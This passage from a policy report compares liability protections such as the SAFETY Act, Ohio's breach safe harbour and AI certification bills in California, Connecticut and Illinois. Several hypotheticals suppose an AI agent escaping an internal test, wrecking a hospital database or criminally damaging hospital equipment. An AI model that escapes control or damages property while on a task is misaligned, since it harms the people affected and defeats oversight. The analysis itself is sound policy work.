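Reactors are also few, similar and slow to change, so an inspector's experience at one plant is useful at the next. Around 2011, 26 utilities owned reactors at 66 American sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. There are fewer frontier developers, so a mutual would have fewer members to bring together but also fewer to share a loss. If five developers had to raise the $15 billion that reactor owners can provide, each would owe $3 billion. Their products also change much faster than reactors. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so an inspection could be out of date within a year.

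Most of the damage from a reactor accident is likely to be near the reactor. After Three Mile Island, adjusters knew which area to visit and which plant had failed. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many countries on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. If agents running the same model damaged several hospitals over a month, the definition would determine whether the hospitals shared one cap or had one each.

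## Legal protection for certified security products and data-security programmes

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from selling products that could save lives. The Act caps the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism technology the Department of Homeland Security has approved. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides what counts as an "act of terrorism", which can determine how much victims of an attack recover. Since 2018, several states have offered a similar bargain for data breaches, in which firms that follow a recognised security standard gain protection from some claims or damages.

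### Designation and Certification

The lower level of approval is called Designation. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the seller must carry as much liability insurance as the department requires and cannot owe more than that amount for any one attack. The department cannot require more cover than private insurers reasonably offer, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. The insurance market therefore helps to set the cap, as it does in Australia. But this cap also applies to claims for death and injury, and all the victims of an attack share it.

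Designation also bars courts from awarding punitive damages against the seller and requires them to deduct from any award whatever the victim can get from other sources, such as health insurance. Victims can claim for emotional harm only if they were also physically hurt.

Suppose the department requires a company that screens visitors at an arena to carry $50 million of insurance. An attacker gets a bomb past its staff and causes $400 million of losses. The victims can recover at most $50 million in total from the company. If a victim has $300,000 in medical bills and her insurer pays $250,000, she can claim only the remaining $50,000 for those bills.

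If the screening company had let its insurance lapse, its liability would still be capped at $50 million, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006). An Australian accountant in the same position would lose her cap. The American rule gives the seller certainty, but it weakens the duty to carry insurance, which is the seller's only duty under the bargain that provides money for victims.

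The higher level, Certification, adds a presumption that the seller can use the "government contractor defence". Judges created this defence for companies that build equipment to the federal government's specifications. The Act extends it to products that companies design themselves and sell to private customers. In the department's view, the defence bars claims that a certified product was badly designed or lacked a proper warning, although the Act does not specify which other claims the defence covers.

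A victim can overturn the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deceived the department or committed other wilful misconduct when it applied. Because proof of careless design is not enough, Certification gives sellers near-immunity from design claims. This is much stronger protection than the presumptions of reasonable care that legislators have offered certified AI developers.

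### What the reviewers look at

The department judges a product before any attack, mainly from documents. For Designation, the applicant must show that the technology worked in operational tests or in earlier use. For Certification, the applicant must also analyse the product's hazards, and the department must review its design and decide whether it will perform as intended and is safe to use.

Reviewers do not receive samples, and they had adopted no standards for evaluating applications when the Department of Homeland Security wrote its *FAQs*. They typically take up to 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. Preparing an application can take much longer. The president of NextGen Security, which installs security systems, said Certification took his company two years but "really set us apart from everyone", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends*.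 The department insists that approval is not an endorsement, but it clearly had marketing value for this company.

The department has little control over a seller after approving its product. It generally attaches no conditions to an approval, because sellers feared that a plaintiff's lawyer would later accuse them of violating one. The seller must report a change that takes the product outside the approved description, but approval never ends automatically or retroactively. If the department does not respond to the report, the changed product is covered.

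A Designation normally lasts five years, and a product deployed during that time stays protected for as long as it is in use, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Designations*. These rules suit the maker of security fencing whose approval, granted in August 2026, runs until 2033, but they would suit fast-changing AI models much less well.

### How many approvals, and for what

The programme started slowly. The department approved six technologies in the programme's first 16 months, and 68 more in the 14 months after March 2005, while it was improving its procedures. HSToday reported that the total had passed 1,000 by about the programme's fifteenth year. HigherGov's *S&T*, a copy of an undated federal listing, gives a total of 1,150. UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate* reports that the department approved 75 in 2025.

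Many of the recent approvals cover security programmes at particular buildings. Approvals in the summer of 2026 included programmes at the Chicago White Sox's stadium and a Manhattan office tower, as well as an emergency messaging platform. Omnilert's AI gun-detection system also has a Designation (Security Sales & Integration, *Omnilert's AI Gun Detection Receives SAFETY Act Designation*). A general-purpose AI model would not normally qualify, because the Act covers only technology designed, modified or procured for the specific purpose of countering terrorism.

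These numbers show that companies want the protection, but not how many of the products exist because of it. Under the Act, the department must consider whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a seller would hold back its technology without protection, but this is one of seven criteria, and an applicant need not meet them all. Another criterion favours products the federal government has already used, although such products evidently did not need the protection to reach their first customer.

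Outsiders cannot easily check how the department weighs these criteria. It keeps applications confidential, including the fact that a company has applied, so outsiders cannot work out how many it rejects. They also cannot tell from the number of approvals whether the approved products stopped any attacks, which would be hard to measure under any system.

### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

In October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a crowd of 22,000 at a music festival, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival site. *Here's Why MGM Is Suing the Las Vegas Shooting Victims* (Morris, 2018) reported that in July 2018 the company filed federal complaints against more than 1,000 people who had attended, asking judges to declare that it was not liable to them. The Conversation counted about 2,500 potential claims,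 which could have cost MGM hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Nevada Independent found no approval under the Act in MGM's name. But MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation to provide security at the concert, and that company's services had a Designation, according to *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018). MGM relied on a regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Litigation management*, that lets victims sue only the seller of an approved technology, not the seller's customers, over how the technology performed in a terrorist attack. The department adopted this rule because a customer that lost such a suit could then sue the seller.

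If MGM was right, victims and their families could have claimed only against the security contractor, and only up to the limit of its required insurance. MGM would have owed nothing, although it had submitted nothing for review and taken on no duties under the Act. A similar rule for AI could protect every company that used a certified developer's model.

The argument had two weak points. MGM needed the shooting to count as an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had made no such finding when MGM sued. The shooting could plausibly have met the Act's definition, which requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and uses weapons or methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition does not mention a political motive.

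The other difficulty was that many victims blamed the hotel, alleging that its staff should have noticed a guest bringing in 21 suitcases of weapons over several days. Smart (2019), in *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting*, objects that this alleged negligence had nothing to do with security at the concert. MGM answered that the victims were hurt because they remained in the line of fire there, so every claim involved the contractor's evacuation plans and exits. By MGM's argument, a hotel could escape liability for its own negligence because a contractor elsewhere had an approved product.

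No court decided whether MGM was right. The company and the victims' lawyers announced a settlement in October 2019, and a Nevada judge approved it the next year at $800 million, most of it from MGM's insurers. MGM probably would not have paid so much if it had been confident of owing nothing, but the victims might have held out for more without the Act. This was the most prominent attempt to use the Act, and Smart notes that nobody had litigated under it before, so its reach remained as uncertain as it had been in 2002.

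### Ohio's defence and the laws that followed

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, protects a firm that suffers a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The law lists several, including the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international ISO 27000 standards. Hospitals and banks can qualify by following the federal security rules that already apply to them. The programme must suit the firm's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, and the firm must follow it in practice.

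Under the Ohio law, the firm bears the burden of proving all this, but if it succeeds, it has a complete defence to tort claims that poor security caused the breach. Other states have copied this safe harbour with smaller or different rewards.

| State and year | What the firm gains | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Defence to tort claims over the breach | Written programme that follows a recognised framework |
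| Utah, 2021 | Similar defence, which also covers claims over its response and its notice to customers | Similar programme, and no failure to act on a known threat |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Similar programme, and no gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa, 2023 | Defence to tort claims over the breach | Similar programme |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, for firms with fewer than 250 employees | Programme that depends on the firm's size |

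A customer with only a tort claim therefore recovers nothing from a compliant firm in Ohio, but can still recover the whole loss in Connecticut or Texas by proving negligence. Even in Ohio, customers could sue for breach of contract, which the defence does not cover.

Texas sets lighter requirements for smaller firms. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures, such as a password policy and staff training. One with 20 to 99 needs a basic set of controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and one with 100 to 249 needs a full framework. In 2024, Tennessee limited class actions over breaches without requiring firms to follow any framework in return.

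In Ohio and the states that followed its model, firms don't need advance approval for their security programmes. If customers sue after a breach, a court decides whether the firm complied. The court can look at what the firm did, whereas the SAFETY Act's reviewers have to predict how a product will perform. But the firm learns whether it is protected only after paying for much of a lawsuit. NIST's framework describes goals and has no pass mark, so experts could easily disagree over whether a firm that left one server unpatched for a month had "reasonably conformed".

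### Little evidence of results

Firms do not register for the Ohio defence, so the state has no count of those that adopted a programme to get it. Few published decisions apply the defence, but it may still be useful, since many breach cases settle and others fail early because the customers cannot show a concrete loss. A firm could use its compliance records to get a cheaper settlement without anyone outside the case knowing. However, a firm that expects to settle cheaply or win anyway has less reason to spend money qualifying for the defence.

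No study seems to show whether the law made breaches rarer in Ohio. Researchers could compare similar firms in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018, but many firms store data on customers across the country and face lawsuits in other states, where Ohio's defence may not help. Reported breaches, like complaints in Australia, can also rise for reasons other than worse conduct, such as better monitoring. The Texas law took effect in September 2025, too recently to provide much evidence.

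### The standard came before the reward

Ohio's legislators could rely on existing security standards, which made the law easy to draft and copy. NIST had published its framework in 2014, ISO's main security standard was older, and private auditors were already certifying firms against the ISO standard. Thousands of firms of different sizes could follow these standards, and many had other reasons to do so, such as demands from customers and insurers. Some of the firms the law protects therefore had a sound programme before 2018 and did not change it.

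The SAFETY Act shows that a legislature can offer legal protection before the regulator has its own standard. The Department of Homeland Security began approving products without one and judged each product separately, which meant long applications and confidential decisions. It used other organisations' standards where they existed. For example, the White Sox's security programme draws on Major League Baseball's best practices. The department's *Block Designations* offer a shorter application to companies that already take part in certain federal cargo-security programmes.

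Legislators could therefore start rewarding AI developers for safety before the field agrees on a standard, but they would need an agency or private body able to judge each developer's practices on their merits. Under Ohio's method, a court would make that judgement, and it would have no equivalent of NIST's framework to consult unless the statute named one.

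## Certifying AI developers: from a 2025 proposal to laws in California and Connecticut

Legislators who want to reward careful AI developers could license private companies to assess them. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the goals of regulation and license several private regulators to pursue them. Each company in a regulated field would have to hire one of the regulators, but could compare their prices and services and switch. Hadfield and Clark expected the regulators to invent better ways of checking companies, partly by using AI.

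*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed making private regulation voluntary. A developer that hired a private regulator and passed its audits would gain protection from some lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would legally require developers to hire a regulator, whereas under Ball's they would do so only if they thought the protection was worth the cost and trouble of an audit.

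### Ball's offer and his reasons for it

A legislature, preferably Congress, would create a commission of outside appointees and officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of NIST. The commission would license private certifiers that had the necessary technical and legal skills and were independent of the AI industry. It would audit the certifiers, investigate suspected negligence and decide whether to renew their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

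Each certifier would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit developers against them every year. The standards might cover defences against prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, monitoring for illicit requests, and public information about risks. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models because developers update their models almost weekly. A certifier could therefore examine a company's internal research as well as its products.

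In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers and ruins $10 million of equipment. The hospital could sue the criminal if he were found, but it could recover from the developer only by proving that one of those exceptions applied. It would need to prove only ordinary negligence if the developer were uncertified.

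Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that developers should not have to answer for everything people do with a general-purpose technology either. He also expects lawsuits to produce poor standards, written by judges and juries with no particular expertise. He thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

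The comparison with utilities only partly supports him. As he acknowledges, governments regulate many of these industries heavily, whereas a developer under his plan would choose its own certifier. An electricity company also has no practical way to tell that a customer is using its power for fraud. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for illicit requests and refuse them, so it can sometimes prevent misuse fairly easily.

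Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to monitor. Ball fears that negligence law would in practice make their developers liable however careful they were, because a plaintiff could always point out that a closed model would have been safer. His plan would let a certifier write separate standards for open-weight models.

His complaint about the cost of lawsuits is stronger as a criticism of the courts than as an argument for a safe harbour. He estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. But his plan would stop the hospital from suing the developer without creating a compensation fund, so the hospital would recover nothing unless it could sue the criminal. He also would not require developers to carry insurance, which pays victims under the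 Australian, nuclear and anti-terrorism schemes.

### Claims the safe harbour would leave open

A certified developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of its models. If an agent escaped from an internal test and damaged the hospital's equipment, the hospital could sue for the full $10 million under negligence law. Ball's proposal also keeps ordinary corporate liability, such as claims over accidents at the company's offices, and all claims under statutes such as consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. The state attorneys general now suing OpenAI over its statements about safety could therefore continue their suits if they relied on consumer-protection statutes.

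Other cases would be harder to classify. If a customer gives an agent an honest instruction and the agent wrecks a hospital's database while carrying it out, nobody has misused the model, so the safe harbour should not apply. In the chatbot suits over suicides, a developer might argue that the user misused its product, and the family might answer that he used it as the company intended. Courts would have to draw the line case by case, which would bring back some of the uncertainty Ball wants to remove. The protection would also be worth less to developers if agents' own mistakes caused a larger share of the harm.

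Developers could lose the safe harbour in three ways. A court could find that the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. The commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified.

These conditions are stricter than those in the Australian schemes, where a chartered accountant's liability stays capped even if she was grossly negligent and ignored her association's code. But the protection is also greater, because someone harmed by a certified developer's ordinary negligence would recover nothing from the developer.

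### Two weaker versions

Ball suggests that legislators could limit the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those that cause less than $500 million in property damage or fewer than a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection.

This would be almost the opposite of a liability cap. Under a $500 million cap, victims who together lost $400 million could recover all of it, and those who lost $600 million could recover five-sixths. Under Ball's threshold, the first group would recover nothing from a merely careless developer, and the second could recover everything. The threshold would give developers a reason to prevent the worst disasters, but a small difference in the estimated damage could decide whether they owed nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars. Ball notes that a neutral third party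 would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

The other version would replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care covering all tort claims, including those over a model's escape from the developer's own tests. Victims would keep the right to sue over misuse, and developers would get weaker protection against a wider range of claims. Ball thought some developers might stay out of the system as a result.

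### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

Developers would pay their certifiers and could switch certifiers, so a certifier might attract business by requiring less of developers. Company auditors face a similar temptation.

Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a certifier's licence. If two developers chose the most lenient certifier and one of them caused a major harm, both could lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

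The threat of revocation may not be credible, because there are so few frontier developers that a single revocation could strip protection from much of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Australia's Professional Standards Councils have the same difficulty with revoking a scheme. A commission that hesitated to revoke would leave lenient certifiers in business. Revocation might also do nothing for the people whose injuries prompted it, unless the statute removed the developer's protection for harm that had already happened.

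London's Alternative Investment Market already relies on competing private gatekeepers. A company must have a nominated adviser to list its shares there and to stay listed. The adviser vouches for the company and has duties to the exchange. The requirement gives the exchange leverage over companies that Ball's commission would lack over a developer willing to go uncertified.

A certifier would also risk little of its own money under Ball's plan. It would lose future fees if it lost its licence, but it would not have to pay the hospital. Legislators could require each certifier to post a bond that victims could claim against, which would make leniency more expensive and give victims some compensation.

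Certifiers might also be too close to the industry, since many people with the right skills have worked for AI developers and may own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still depend on developers for income.

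### California's first version: almost complete protection

California's SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. The state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time, and these would certify AI models and applications. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

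The protection was much broader than Ball's. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, certification would give a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except over intentional misconduct. The defence would cover both the developer and companies that used a certified product, whether or not anyone had misused the product. The committee called this "near total immunity", although it was strictly a safe harbour, because the product had to be certified when the injury occurred.

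The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars and sends them out despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover damages from neither the company nor the developer. Ball's version would have left the family a claim, since the death did not result from misuse, and the company's behaviour might also have been reckless.

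The committee also thought the bill would discourage companies from looking for dangers. A company that investigated a certified product and found a fault might later be accused of intentional misconduct and lose its defence, while one that never looked would keep it. Critics of negligence law make a similar complaint about the records developers create when they test their own models.

Consumer groups and trade associations both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take a good standard into account, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier had set a bad one. Three civil-society groups objected that a developer could cut corners recklessly and keep its defence. They added that the developer would keep it even if the attorney general was already acting against its certifier, as long as the certificate was still in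 force when the injury happened.

The trade associations had different complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce said that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and worried that certifiers would get too little input from industry. These groups opposed the bill when it offered the most legal protection. They represent many companies besides frontier developers, but their opposition suggests that this protection alone would not have won the industry's support.

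Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. The civil-society groups wondered whether anyone besides Fathom could. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one certifier but did not let him change an applicant's plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence. With only one or two applicants, he would have had little choice but to accept their plans.

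### A presumption that was easy to overturn

McNerney agreed at the April 2025 hearing to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Only developers would benefit from the presumption, and certifiers would approve particular models and applications instead of companies. The attorney general would have to set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans. The committee then passed the bill by ten votes to none.

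A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The hospital would have needed evidence of carelessness anyway, and that same evidence would have overturned the presumption. The certificate might still have helped the developer persuade a jury or negotiate a settlement, but the amendment removed nearly all of the legal advantage.

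The presumption's effect depended mainly on how much evidence was needed to rebut it. If the bill had required clear and convincing evidence, as the SAFETY Act does for certified products, the presumption would have remained a serious obstacle for victims.

The committee's staff said the presumption might lead people to file claims they would not otherwise have filed, but did not explain why a rule that favoured developers would have this effect. It seems more likely that the rule would have discouraged a few weak claims and had little effect on strong ones.

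### From a state commission to a list of approved auditors

McNerney dropped the presumption in January 2026. Under the new version, a state commission on AI standards and safety would choose the certifiers, renamed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would still certify models and applications. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records TechNet's objection that the plan now "lacks clear incentives" and adequate guardrails. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

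By June 2026 the bill described two levels of safety standard. The lower one would test whether a system complied with state law, and the higher one whether it went substantially beyond that. IVOs would apply the higher standard, so a careful developer could show customers that it had done more than the law required. This possible commercial reward replaced the legal one.

The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet warned of conflicting standards across states. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists these groups and one local business association as the bill's opponents. The Consumer Attorneys and the civil-society groups, which had attacked the liability protection, are no longer on the list.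 The bill also gained supporters, including the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI.

At the same hearing McNerney accepted an amendment on the use of audits in court. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit of it under one of the commission's standards would be relevant to the case but would not decide it.

The legislature removed the commission and the two levels of standard before the bill passed. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

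| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the certifiers | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except over intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | State commission | No special protection |
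| July 2026, with committee amendments | State commission | Relevant evidence |
| Act signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence |

### What the California act provides

The act contains no immunity, safe harbour, liability cap or presumption. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), helps a developer in court by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat compliance in much the same way, so this rule probably changes little. Under the act, failing to follow one of its standards is also not enough by itself to establish liability.

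The rule on evidence could even help a victim. If an auditor had warned that a model's defences were weak and the developer had released the model anyway, the hospital's lawyer would want the jury to hear about the audit. A developer that expected a critical report might therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

The act requires the Government Operations Agency, a state body, to write rules by 1 January 2028 for approving and removing IVOs. An IVO must have enough technical expertise and manage its conflicts of interest. The developer may pay it at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A developer that disliked an IVO's conclusions could still hire a different one the following year.

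The state will not require any developer to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The agency then has up to a year to write its rules, so there may be no approved IVOs until 2028.

The public will also learn less than it would have under earlier versions of the bill. The 2025 version would have required each certifier to report the combined results of its assessments, the corrections it ordered and whether developers made them. Under the act, an IVO reports on its own methods, governance and funding, and can redact trade secrets and security information. The agency must also state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system. An IVO's report may still influence customers, but the developer cannot present it as the state's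 approval.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed a narrower measure in 2026 as part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Public Act 26-15), which also covers subjects such as AI companions and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. Section 33 creates a pilot programme in which the state approves private verifiers for a defined scope of work. A developer that passes verification can use it as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage if the claim falls within that scope.

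Suppose a developer passes the checks of a verifier approved to assess defences against cyberattacks. If criminals then used the developer's model to attack the hospital, the developer could tell the jury about the verification. It could not do so if a family sued over its chatbot's advice to a suicidal user, because the verifier never examined that risk. It also could not use the verification against the state attorney general, because that would not be a private claim.

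The developer also loses the use of the verification if it was reckless, misrepresented the facts or failed to correct faults. If the verifier had reported a weakness in April and the developer had left it open until the attack in June, the developer could not present itself to the jury as a verified company. Connecticut therefore ties its reward to conduct more closely than Australia does, but the reward is so small that a developer may not worry much about losing it. A victim would probably need the verifier's records to prove that the fault had not been corrected.

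The Connecticut OLR's *sHB 5222* (2026), a 6 May analysis by the legislature's research office, describes an amendment to a separate consumer-protection bill that would replace section 33 with a substantially similar pilot. The Department of Consumer Protection could approve up to five verifiers, and a research institute would evaluate the programme and make recommendations. Developers would face much the same choice under either version.

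That evaluation could be the pilot's most useful feature. None of the other bargains began by requiring a study of a few cases before extending the offer to everyone. But five verifiers with few clients would provide little evidence about safety, and even less about lawsuits, which can take years. The institute could more realistically learn which developers volunteered, what faults the verifiers found and whether the developers corrected them.

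### Other states and Congress

Other states have taken up the idea but have not agreed on one version. Virginia chose to study it, and legislators in Ohio and Minnesota introduced bills. TechNet cited the Ohio bill, HB 628, when it warned California about incompatible standards. Ball had hoped to avoid this problem by letting certifiers work across state lines, and preferred a single federal system for the same reason.

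In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal bill that used IVOs differently. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the law and had an adequate safety framework. A federal centre would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer possible violations to the US attorney general.

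This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea than to Ball's, because the law would supply the IVOs with customers. The Illinois legislature also chose a mandate in May 2026, when it voted to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers.

### Will developers volunteer?

Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer expects to face $200 million of misuse claims a year and to lose half of them, for an expected cost of $100 million. A safe harbour like Ball's would save it nearly all of that. A presumption that reduced its chance of losing from 50% to 45% would save $10 million, and an audit that reduced it to 49% would save $2 million. If certification cost $5 million a year, the developer would have a legal reason to volunteer for the safe harbour or the presumption, but not for the audit alone. California's actual offer lost value in much the same order between 2025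 and 2026.

Victims lose whatever the developer saves in damages. The safe harbour in this example would cost them nearly $100 million a year, so certification would have to prevent a great deal of harm to leave them better off. The audit rule would cost them only $2 million. California's legislators gave up most of the incentive they could have offered developers, but avoided most of the damage a poor certifier could do.

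Ball also gave developers a reason to volunteer that does not depend on lawsuits. They want to sell AI to hospitals, banks and other cautious customers, and he thought a semi-official certificate might matter more to them than a government fine. CIO Dive reports that many companies already pay for outside audits of their AI systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that California's system would make it easier to find an assessor, and called the system a first step towards audits that the law requires or customers expect. Newsom signed a second law the same day, AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

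Some large developers also say they want compulsory audits. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI said it would prefer federal law to require technical assessments and called the California laws a step in the right direction. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for the power to block those that fail. A developer that expects such a law could hire an IVO early to prepare for it and influence the standards.

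The developers most likely to volunteer for these reasons already test their models carefully and expect a good report. An audit may add some outside scrutiny of their work but few new safety practices. A developer with weak safeguards has more to fear from an audit, and neither California nor Connecticut offers it much in return for taking that risk. A large legal benefit might persuade it to volunteer, but it would also gain the most from finding a lenient certifier.

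## Protection for publishing safety documents, and audits without protection

Two other bills, the federal RISE Act of 2025 and Illinois's SB 3444 of 2026, offered developers much more legal protection than California or Connecticut did, without requiring an audit. They would have given a safe harbour to developers that published documents about their models' safety, but neither became law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year and gives them no protection from lawsuits in return.

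### The RISE Act: errors in professional work

On 12 June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which concerns AI products that doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" use when they serve clients. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), a developer would owe nothing for such a product's errors if it published a model card and a model specification before release and kept them current. The model card describes the product's training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations, and the specification sets out how the developer has instructed the model to behave. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it suits.

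Suppose a doctor uses an AI product to check a prescription, the product recommends ten times the right dose, and the patient suffers $2 million of harm. Under this bill, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had tested the product carelessly. If a court decided that a careful doctor would have trusted the recommendation, the patient would recover nothing from anyone. The Australian schemes limit the professional's liability, whereas this bill would leave the professional fully liable and protect the supplier. The bill also has no exception for death or injury.

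The bill would remove protection from a developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, and it would not block state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after it released a new version or discovered a serious new way the product fails. If a developer learned on 1 March that its product confused two drugs, it would have until 31 March to publish a warning. It would keep its protection for an injury on 20 March, unless its conduct was reckless. If it had still not published the warning by 10 April, it would lose protection for an injury that day, but only if the missing warning caused the injury.

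The deadline for disclosing a newly found fault starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that tested less would have fewer warnings to publish. Nobody would check the documents before a lawsuit. The bill measures a model card against industry standards and competitors' cards, so a thin card might qualify if competitors' cards were thin too. Its rule on secrecy is stricter, because a developer could withhold parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

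Leading developers already published model cards in 2025, so the bill would partly have rewarded them for an existing practice. It also would not have helped OpenAI against the chatbot suits brought by users' families, because those users were not clients of a professional using ChatGPT. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress had not enacted it by its intended start date of 1 December 2025.

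### Illinois SB 3444: protection for the largest disasters

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, which it defines as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

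The safe harbour covers only "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it.

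A developer would escape liability for such a disaster only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also need to have published a safety and security protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report at release that summarised its risk assessments and its response to them.

The bill requires no audit. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could apparently qualify by stating that it would use none. The developer could also redact both documents to protect trade secrets and other proprietary information, and could skip them for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated.

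Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing to let a federal agency study and evaluate their models. The federal route comes closest to an outside check, but the developer would not have to do well on the agency's tests to keep its protection.

Ball had suggested limiting his safe harbour to smaller incidents, so that developers would still have to worry about the worst ones. SB 3444 instead limits protection to larger incidents. If an agent criminally destroyed $10 million of equipment at each of 99 hospitals, a negligent developer would owe $990 million. With one more hospital, the damage would reach $1 billion and the developer would owe nothing. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue in court that its model had done more damage than the victims said. The definition does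 not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to combine separate incidents to reach the threshold.

### A protocol followed carelessly

A hypothetical developer promises in its published protocol that, before it releases a model, staff will test whether the model can help people make biological weapons and a senior manager will review the results. The staff use an old set of questions that misses the newest methods. The manager glances at the results and approves the release. A terrorist group then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 300 people.

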